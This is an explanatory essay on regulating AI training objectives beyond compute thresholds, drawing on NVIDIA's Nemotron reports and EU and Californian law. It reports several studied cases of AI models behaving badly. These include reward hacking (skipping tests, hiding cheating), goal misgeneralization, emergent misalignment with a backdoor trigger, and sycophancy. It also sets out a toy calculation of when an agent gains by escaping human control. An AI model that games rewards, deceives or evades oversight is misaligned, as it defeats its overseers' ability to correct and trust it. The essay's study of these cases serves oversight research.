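# Governing AI training objectives beyond compute thresholds

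## Training objectives, rewards and what there is to oversee

A training objective is the score that training pushes an AI model to improve. For a chess program, it might be the number of games won. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on many different scores, some in sequence and some at the same time. Most AI rules don't cover these scores. They use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, to decide which models need oversight. A developer can calculate that number without saying what the operations were for, so governing training objectives means asking about that purpose.

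NVIDIA, the American chip maker, publishes unusually detailed technical reports on its Nemotron language models. Readers can use them to follow a model through its training stages and see which stages use a score.

### How a language model gets its objectives

Training begins with text. The model takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function, which is a formula for how wrong an output is, then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

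$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss. NVIDIA did this over 20 trillion tokens for the model it documents in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), "Ultra" for short. The formula doesn't measure helpfulness or harm. At this stage, called pre-training, the developer shapes the model mainly by choosing the text, and for the last 5 trillion tokens NVIDIA switched to a mixture that favoured quality over variety.

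Everything after this first large pass is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses much the same loss but trains on worked examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The examples set the objective, so deciding how to filter them is a decision about the objective. NVIDIA, for instance, screened recordings of software repair for attempts that edited code and never ran the tests. Models from other companies generated much of Ultra's fine-tuning material, so Ultra could learn habits those models had acquired in their own training.

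The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, receives a score (the reward) and is updated to score higher. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes the simplest form of this loop. The model receives a question and produces several candidate answers $a_1,\dots,a_G$. A grader $V$, also called a verifier, returns $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The update makes the answers that scored 1 more likely and the rest less likely. For Ultra, NVIDIA had the model make 16 attempts at each task. This kind of RL is "now a standard stage of post-training", according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

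A training environment consists of a task and its tools, data and grader. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small one in full. Each task shows the model a broken configuration for an AI training job, with some logs, and the model must name the fault and correct the settings. A fixed program recomputes the right values and awards partial credit. In an early version, metadata in the prompts leaked the answers, so a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296. A model trained on the early version could have earned full reward by learning the keyword rule, without learning to diagnose faults.

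Many of the things developers want have no answer that a program can check. What makes a reply tactful, say? For these cases developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the steps. People compare pairs of outputs. The developer fits a reward model $\hat r_\phi$ to those judgements, commonly with a cross-entropy loss of the form

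$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\phi(x_{\text{preferred}}) - \hat r_\phi(x_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the loss is small when the preferred output scores well above the rejected one. The language model then trains to maximise the average of $\hat r_\phi(x)$ over its own outputs, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

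The reward here is a prediction of approval, which can differ from quality. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human ratings to grasp an object. The raters saw only two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which made it appear to be grasping it. NVIDIA reports a related problem with Ultra's predecessors and related models. More capable language models tended to exploit weaknesses in the reward model more, which is a form of overoptimisation. NVIDIA responded by using a larger reward model, which it presents as a mitigation.

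Ultra's last large stage had a different kind of score again. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models, each with its own recipe. Ultra then wrote answers, and for every token the relevant teacher supplied

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t),$$

which is positive where the teacher finds the token $y_t$ more likely, given the text so far $s_t$, than Ultra does. The objective at this point is to resemble the teacher. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) NVIDIA uses imitation much earlier as well, training the base model for a trillion tokens to match the predictions of a larger one. Someone who read only the code for such a stage would find a formula for similarity and no sign of what the teacher had learned to do.

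### A boat race that nobody finished

The best-known case of a badly chosen reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company was using RL to train agents to play video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

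The agent settled in an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The agent played very well by the standard written into the code, but the standard was flawed. Designers often run this risk because, according to OpenAI, it is difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what they want, so they use an imperfect proxy that is easy to measure.

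Language models also engage in reward hacking, which means scoring highly by exploiting a fault in the reward without doing what the designers intended. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the task was to complete a partly written program so that all its tests passed. One attempt added a few lines that made the test software skip every test. Over the training run, two such exploits eventually affected nearly all the training environments, until staff noticed each one and patched the bugs by hand.

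### What the designers want, what the code rewards, what the model pursues

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article that borrows its central idea from AI safety research, defines three terms that help describe what went wrong in CoastRunners. The ideal specification is a hypothetical one that would fully capture what the designers want, which in CoastRunners was to win the race. The design specification is the one they actually use to build the system, in this case to collect as many points as possible. The revealed specification is the one that best describes how the finished system behaves, which was to go round in circles crashing into things.

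An overseer can examine what developers want a model to do, what its training rewards, and what the model pursues, but each requires different evidence. Developers' wishes are in their heads and partly in documents, such as the specifications some publish for how their models should behave. The rewards are in code and data. An overseer can infer what the model pursues only from its behavior. Mismatches can arise between the developers' wishes and the rewards, or between the rewards and what the model pursues.

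CoastRunners broke between wish and code. The agent did what the reward asked. This is a misspecified objective, in the usage of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where goal misspecification means that the objective used in training fails to capture the designers' intentions. (The law article uses "misspecification" more loosely, for any divergence between the ideal and the revealed specification. The narrower sense is more use to an overseer, since the two breaks need different repairs.)

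The standard example of a mismatch between the coded reward and what the model learns also comes from a game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Getting the coin earned 10 points and everything else earned 0, which is hard to fault as a reward because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin. But during training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent learned something like "move right". When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

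"Something like" is a necessary hedge, because moving towards the wall at the end of the level would also explain the behaviour, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "move right" over it. A learned objective is inferred from behaviour, and the definition proposed in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is also based on behaviour. Under this definition, a model has learned the wrong goal if it remains capable of the intended task in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The model doesn't need to have a goal or desire explicitly represented inside it. A model that simply gets stuck in the new setting doesn't meet the definition, because it has failed in competence, which is usually less worrying.

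Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward. An inspector who read only the one-line reward function would have correctly found no error in it, but wrongly concluded that the agent had learned the intended goal. For oversight, the objective therefore has to include both the scoring rule and the situations in which the model earns its score.

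It is less settled how far this carries over from games to language models. Shah and colleagues give one example in which they prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten arithmetic problems. Each had two unknown values, and the correct procedure was to ask the user for them. When then given a sum with no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?" This behavior came from the prompt rather than from training, so the example is closer to an analogy than to evidence about post-training.

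*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both faults can also occur in the same system. An overseer therefore cannot tell from bad behaviour alone which fault to look for. Rewriting the reward would have fixed the problem in the boat example but not in the coin example.

### Why there is no one reward function to disclose

CoastRunners and CoinRun each had a single reward. Current language models do not. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) NVIDIA counted 21 environments and 37 datasets in reinforcement learning alone, on subjects from competition mathematics to resisting attempts to get round the model's safety training. The company runs several of them together within a single training run, an approach it sets out in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The graders have little in common. A selection from the training of Ultra and its teachers:

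| What the model practises | What decides the reward |
|---|---|
| Repairing software | Hidden tests on the finished code, pass or fail |
| Resisting malicious instructions planted in a document | A program that checks whether the model made the tool call the attacker wanted |
| Chat | A reward model that compares two answers |
| Following instructions | A program or another language model, depending on the task |
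| Admitting that it does not know | A reward for abstaining, which NVIDIA kept recalibrating during training |

If a regulator ordered NVIDIA to disclose Ultra's reward function, the graders alone would reveal little. The regulator would also need the tasks, as CoinRun showed, and the proportions in which training mixed them, since a grader applied to a tenth of the tasks has less influence than one applied to half. Disclosure would also have to cover adjustments made outside the graders. In software repair, NVIDIA left unfinished attempts out of the loss and penalised malformed tool calls separately, because scoring by the test result alone sometimes rewarded or punished the wrong thing. The abstention reward changed during training, as did OpenAI's environments when its staff patched them, so a description that was accurate when a run began may be false by the end. The rewards used to train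 the teachers matter too. Some training material comes from outside the company. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, for example, tests five sets of tasks built by a vendor, Surge AI.

That experiment also shows that a list of graders only loosely predicts the results of training. A version of the model trained only on single requests gained 8.3 points on a test of multi-turn conversations. This gain was welcome, but nobody could have predicted it from the grader.

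Disclosure is still possible. NVIDIA has released much of its data, many of its environments and the reward model it used for Ultra's chat training. But that is a large body of software and data, and an order to hand over "the reward function" would leave the developer to decide which part to send. It is harder to tell from outside whether the leading closed models come out of similar pipelines, though OpenAI's account of exploits in "nearly all training environments" suggests that their training also uses many environments.

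### What compute counts, and what oversight can do

Training compute is easier to pin down. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and a common rule of thumb allows six operations for every active parameter and every token. Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, so its pre-training took roughly

$$6 \times (55 \times 10^{9}) \times (20 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

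Rules with a compute threshold impose duties once this count passes a set amount. The training objective has little effect on the count. Ultra's two main rounds of fine-tuning covered at most about 70 billion tokens, which by the same rule is around a third of one per cent of the pre-training figure. Reinforcement learning adds more, since the model has to generate every attempt. But if NVIDIA had reversed the grader for planted instructions, so that the model was rewarded for obeying the attacker, each attempt would have used about the same amount of compute.

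Overseers can address the training objective itself in four ways. They can require a record of it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes such records for RL systems, on the ground that much of the risk enters when designers specify the task, before there is any output to test. These "Reward Reports" would state what a system optimises and why, and would be updated as the system changes. Overseers can also inspect the objective by checking graders and tasks for faults like the leaked answers in the debugging environment. They can restrict it by forbidding certain rewards or requiring others. For example, OpenAI advises developers against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, because in its experiments the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it; a regulator could turn such advice into a rule. Finally, overseers can verify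 the objective by establishing that the training run that produced the model used the graders, data and settings the developer declared.

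## What a compute threshold can and cannot tell an overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

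Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate training compute to within 30 per cent before the large pre-training run begins. A developer can contest its model's classification, mainly by showing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so a carefully designed reward presumably would not either.

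The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* explains. These large developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and a framework for handling catastrophic risks (roughly, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same $10^{26}$ figure, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

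### Working out the number

For standard language models the Commission accepts much the same rule of thumb that gave the figure for NVIDIA's Ultra:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way a neural network learns. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software works out how to adjust it.

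A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is well above the EU threshold and about a third of California's, so the model would face the EU's heaviest duties and fall outside the Californian law. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model trained with about this much compute. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator puts the figure at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

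It is less clear whether Ultra crosses the EU threshold. Its pre-training compute of $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is below the threshold, but the Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute spent generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly available, including samples the developer discarded. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train reward models and "parent" models whose outputs a new model learns to imitate. On that reading, NVIDIA could omit the compute used to train the reward model that judged Ultra's chat and the ten or more teacher models that supplied its last large objective, even though these models determined much of what Ultra was trained to do.

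### The case for counting compute

The fullest defence of compute thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They start from scaling laws, the measured patterns in how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. A lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability brings more risk because people can misuse a stronger model for more things and more people will come to rely on it.

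Their other arguments are practical. A developer can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training starts, when no model exists to test. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, so monitoring compute could also be a basis for verifying training runs. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which reduces the benefit of evasion. And because compute costs money, the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them.

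Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that re-measuring compute each time another company fine-tunes a model would be impractical. They concede that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their 1 per cent figure also dates from before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. Leaving out later training matters more to an overseer interested in objectives than to one interested in capability, because most of the rewards are introduced after pre-training.

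### The criticisms, and the reply that a threshold is only a filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, draws on her essay and identifies two weak links, the first of which is between compute and capability. Better data, post-training and model designs all raise capability without a matching rise in compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images, and a year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips. Cohere also lists small language models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B.

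That comparison needs some care, because parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of the compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. The comparison still supports the point, but less strongly.

Newer evidence in *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) also points this way. Using scores from more than 5,000 openly available models, Puri finds that the model size needed to reach one fixed average score on a set of benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Here too, developers may have compensated for smaller size with longer training, and Puri warns that they may have tuned models to the benchmarks. Still, any fixed threshold will let through more capable models each year.

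The second weak link Cohere identifies is between capability and risk. Two equally capable models can pose different risks because of their training data, the setting people use them in, and how much their developers optimised them for safety. The last factor is closely related to training objectives, though Cohere treats it as one of several.

One of Cohere's complaints, made in July 2024, was that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so present risks might go unaddressed. That complaint is now outdated. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B that same month, and by April 2026 the concern was that too many models would meet the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months.

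The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request, is less critical of compute thresholds. It compares thresholds based on the developer, cost, the model's measured performance and the model's impact. It finds compute the most attractive cost-based measure, but advises combining it with other metrics for most purposes and including a way to change both the metric and the number.

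Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they don't want it to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. But they reply that Hooker mistakes the purpose of a threshold. They think it should be an initial filter that picks out models for notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine what the developer must do. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, adds that without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt small companies most.

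The reply works against most of the objections about capability. A filter can tolerate false alarms because testing will clear the harmless models. Missed models are a more serious problem, but lowering the threshold to catch them would also catch more harmless ones. Puri estimated the compute needed to run disinformation, voice-cloning and similar campaigns, and found that ordinary work such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures needed more. His figures are for running models, so they apply only loosely to training thresholds, but a rule strict enough to stop the campaigns would clearly catch a lot of ordinary work too.

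In Europe, most of the pressure is to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany want a higher one to spare their own companies. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but by April the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

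### Equal compute, different rewards

This argument is about how well compute predicts what a model can do. Nobody in it claims that compute shows what the model was trained to do. It doesn't, because the formula has terms for parameters and tokens but none for the loss function, the grader or the reward.

Reversing a grader, as in the case of NVIDIA's planted instructions, therefore barely changes the compute total. The model's answers may become somewhat longer or shorter, but an overseer who saw only the totals for the original and reversed runs could not tell which was which.

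OpenAI once accidentally trained a language model on a reversed reward, an error that would not have shown up in the run's compute total. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a way that human raters liked. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the penalty that kept the model close to ordinary language, so the output stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

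For a large model, this is a reason to look further, and a threshold at least gives the overseer an occasion to do so. Once a model is above the EU threshold, the Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of that model's lifecycle, and the duty to assess risk continues throughout. The duty covers even small updates, and would cover one like the 2025 change that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. The threshold fails in a different way when someone other than the developer changes the model's objective using too little compute to trigger any duty.

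### How little compute it takes

Take a model with 32 billion parameters and 6,000 training examples, and assume about 500 tokens per example. That makes 3 million tokens, and one pass through them costs

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can perform $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so this would take one chip about half an hour at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice. The EU threshold is about 17 million times higher.

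| Training run or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| EU guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ |
| Pre-training of NVIDIA's Ultra | $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | $10^{25}$ |
| 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| California and New York | $10^{26}$ |

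In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the replies.

On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The eight questions overstate the effect, since the rate was about 6 per cent on a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance. They also repeated the training on open models, including a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, the size used in the calculation above. The effect was weaker there, at about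 5 per cent on the eight questions.

The controls are the most useful part for an overseer. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained GPT-4o on secure code instead. It also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The two insecure-code datasets trained the model to produce the same answers and used nearly the same compute, but the assistant was deceiving the user only in the original one. An inspector would have needed the whole training example to see that difference, as in CoinRun, where the coin's position mattered more than the reward function.

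Later work made the effect stronger and found it in smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Misaligned answers reached 40 per cent in some models, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using graders that rewarded bad answers in one narrow field. They found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the damage, so a compute threshold would miss the repair as well as the fault.

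A model's answers about enslaving people, given to a researcher in a chat window, don't show that it would pursue any plan. A badly behaved model with half a billion parameters is also not much of a danger. But the technique doesn't depend on the model being small. Someone who fine-tunes an openly released model above the EU threshold starts with all of its capabilities, which another company has already paid for.

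### The EU's rule for people who modify a model

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the legal "provider" of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for any other.

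The test is relative for a sensible reason. Putting a given amount of new data through a larger model costs more, so a fixed number would bear harder on people who work with large models. If the modifier trains all the parameters, $P$ is the same on both sides and cancels:

$$6 P D_{\text{new}} > \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 P D_{\text{original}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\text{new}} > \tfrac{1}{3} D_{\text{original}}.$$

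For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion more to reach the threshold, which is 10 billion examples of 500 tokens each. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their model on only 6,000 examples.

The European Commission recognizes that few modifications will meet the threshold at present and calls the test forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as an advantage because most fine-tuning brings no new duties. Small companies adapt models every day for harmless purposes, and there is a good case for exempting them. A modifier who meets the threshold has to document only the modification, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the full risk duties apply.

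The Commission's written standard is a significant change in systemic risk, which is the right criterion, but its numerical test measures compute. A narrow change of objective might change systemic risk significantly while using less than a millionth of the compute needed to meet that test. The modifier would then not count as the provider. The original developer remains responsible for its own model but may never learn that the modification exists. The Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative and promises case-by-case assessment, so it could act on an obviously dangerous modification, but it would first have to learn of it from something other than a compute report.

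California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, used a fixed number for the same purpose. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have covered fine-tuned versions of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The same changes would have fallen even further below that threshold.

### Triggers based on the developer, its spending or its model's abilities

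A law can also choose whom to oversee based on characteristics of the company, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue test. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was passing, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) goes further. It argues for regulating the large developer as an organisation, with a trigger such as annual AI research and development spending, because much of the risk lies in how a company works rather than in the properties of any one model.

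A company-wide duty has an advantage for overseeing training objectives because it covers every training run, including a half-hour fine-tune or a change to one grader, and models used only internally. The overseer no longer has to wait for a model to reach a compute threshold. The drawback is that coverage depends entirely on how the rule defines the company. Revenue is a poor guide to a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Spending is better, though spending on training runs largely tracks compute and misses the same things. The *California Report* expressed scepticism about generic developer-based thresholds, such as the number of employees, which is little indication of what a company is building.

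Transformer argues that several of the alternatives would catch a dangerous capability too late, because a model's number of users and demonstrated impact are unknown until people are using it. Some of these measures can still supplement compute. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk without reference to the threshold, and it has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

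Most critics of compute would prefer to measure tested capability, which is closer to what they care about. But tests take much more work than calculating training compute, and a developer can run them only once there is a model to test, so Heim and Koessler keep them for the second stage. Like compute, capability tests also don't show what a model was trained to pursue. A test of whether a model can write working code or explain how to make a toxin measures ability, and two models with equal ability may have been trained with opposite rewards. Even a test of behaviour could miss the difference. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and without the phrase it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

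A workable scheme would probably select large developers by compute and spending together, then impose duties when certain events occur inside the company, such as a new grader or a change in the mix of training tasks, however much compute those changes use. The scheme would still not cover someone outside these companies who trains a downloaded model on a rented chip. An overseer can reach that person mainly through the developer that released the weights.

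## Choosing what kind of rule to write about objectives

If a large developer must answer to a regulator whenever it changes a grader, the law must specify the developer's duty. The law could require the developer to describe its rewards, follow certain steps in building them, keep certain goals out of them, or train towards goals the government has chosen.

Take an invented company that runs a companion chatbot, an app that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. It scores each reply $x$ with

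$$R(x) = q(x) + \lambda\, m(x),$$

where $q$ is a quality score from 0 to 1, $m$ is the number of extra minutes the reply should keep the user in the app, and $\lambda$ is the weight the company gives to those minutes. A lonely user says goodnight. One possible reply suggests ringing a friend tomorrow ($q=0.8$, $m=1$), and another begs the user to stay ($q=0.6$, $m=6$). With $\lambda$ at zero the friendly reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With $\lambda$ at 0.05 the begging reply wins by 0.90 to 0.85, and training makes begging more likely.

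### Four ways to regulate the same reward

A disclosure duty would require the company to report the formula, the value of $\lambda$ and any later changes to either. The legislature wouldn't have to decide whether 0.05 is too high. Gilbert and colleagues, who proposed Reward Reports, expect trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups to use such records, and litigants to contest the choices in them. The EU already has similar documentation duties. But a company could still reward begging, as long as it disclosed that it did.

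A rule on reward design governs the steps a company takes in building the reward. It might require the company to test the quality score on begging and flattering replies before training with it, or bar staff responsible for growth from setting $\lambda$. A rule against grading a model's written reasoning would also be a design rule. Design rules can catch faults that nobody could have named in advance, such as the reward in CoastRunners that let the boat score points by circling in a lagoon.

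A ban would fix $\lambda$ at zero. It is the most direct remedy when lawmakers already know which objective does the harm.

The government could also decide what $q$ measures. The argument for this is that somebody has to, and Gilbert and colleagues write that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy". Companies now make most of those decisions.

| Type of rule | What the drafter must define | What would show a breach | How to comply in name only |
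|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which graders, data and changes belong in the record | Code or logs that differ from the record | Describe predicted minutes as "user satisfaction" |
| Reward design | The procedure, and what counts as passing it | Missing test results, or a grader altered after its test | Test the grader only on easy cases |
| Ban on an objective | The objective, and what counts as training towards it | A forbidden term in the reward, or messages showing that another term stands in for it | Set $\lambda$ to zero and reward something that rises with time spent |
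| Objective set by the state | The desired behaviour, precisely enough to score | Answers that miss the standard | Refuse awkward questions, or train on the test |

The substitution in the third row can happen without bad intent. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic. The company said that several changes had together weakened its main safeguard against flattery, and that one of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings don't measure time spent, so a ban on rewarding engagement might well have missed them.

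A company can also leave engagement out of training but select for it when choosing which version of a model to release. Suppose it trains ten versions, and users spend 30 minutes a day with the average version, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes between versions. If the differences follow a normal distribution and the company measures them accurately, the most engaging of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, at about 33 minutes. By releasing that version, the company selects for engagement without ever rewarding it in training, and it can start the next round of training from the same version. A ban on "optimising for engagement" therefore has to cover release decisions too.

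### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) proposes a much broader ban. It argues that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. It singles out RL agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people may withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process.

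A toy calculation shows why the length of the plan matters. RL designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Suppose an obedient agent earns 1 per step. Escaping human control would take 50 steps, during which it earns nothing, and would then bring 1.1 per step because nobody could withhold anything. Ignoring the chance of failure, escape pays if

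$$\frac{1.1\,\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad 1.1\,\gamma^{50} > 1.$$

The left side of the last inequality is about 0.67 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent does better to obey, and about 1.05 for $\gamma = 0.999$, so it does better to escape. The two cases differ only in the weight the agent's objective places on the future.

Heim and Koessler's approach of filtering and then testing won't work for such agents if Cohen and colleagues are right that testing is unlikely to uncover the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers can't easily find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it a chance to do so. So the ban has to apply before the system exists. Cohen and colleagues would support it with mandatory reporting and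 controls on production.

Since 2024, commercial development has moved towards the long-horizon training that the proposed ban would restrict. Laboratories train models on increasingly long tasks because customers want agents that finish whole jobs. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had trained its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task, and reported that the model had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. A ban that counted a day as "long" would cover this mainstream product, while one that counted only years would leave nearly all current training alone.

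It is also unclear how well the argument about withheld reward fits these models. A coding model typically receives reward during training, and its users then run it with fixed weights and no reward. Whether it still seeks anything like reward during use depends on its learned objective, which can't be determined from the training code. But Cohen and colleagues extend their argument to long-term planners in general, and rewarding only the final result of a long task favours models that plan. The evidence doesn't justify treating every coding agent as the system they describe, but it also doesn't show that longer training tasks are harmless.

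A regulator would still need a unit for measuring length. Faster chips reduce the number of hours, and a developer can reduce the number of steps by bundling several commands into one. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously. An inspector could observe these sequences in a finished agent, but they reflect how people use it, which may differ from what the developer trained it to do.

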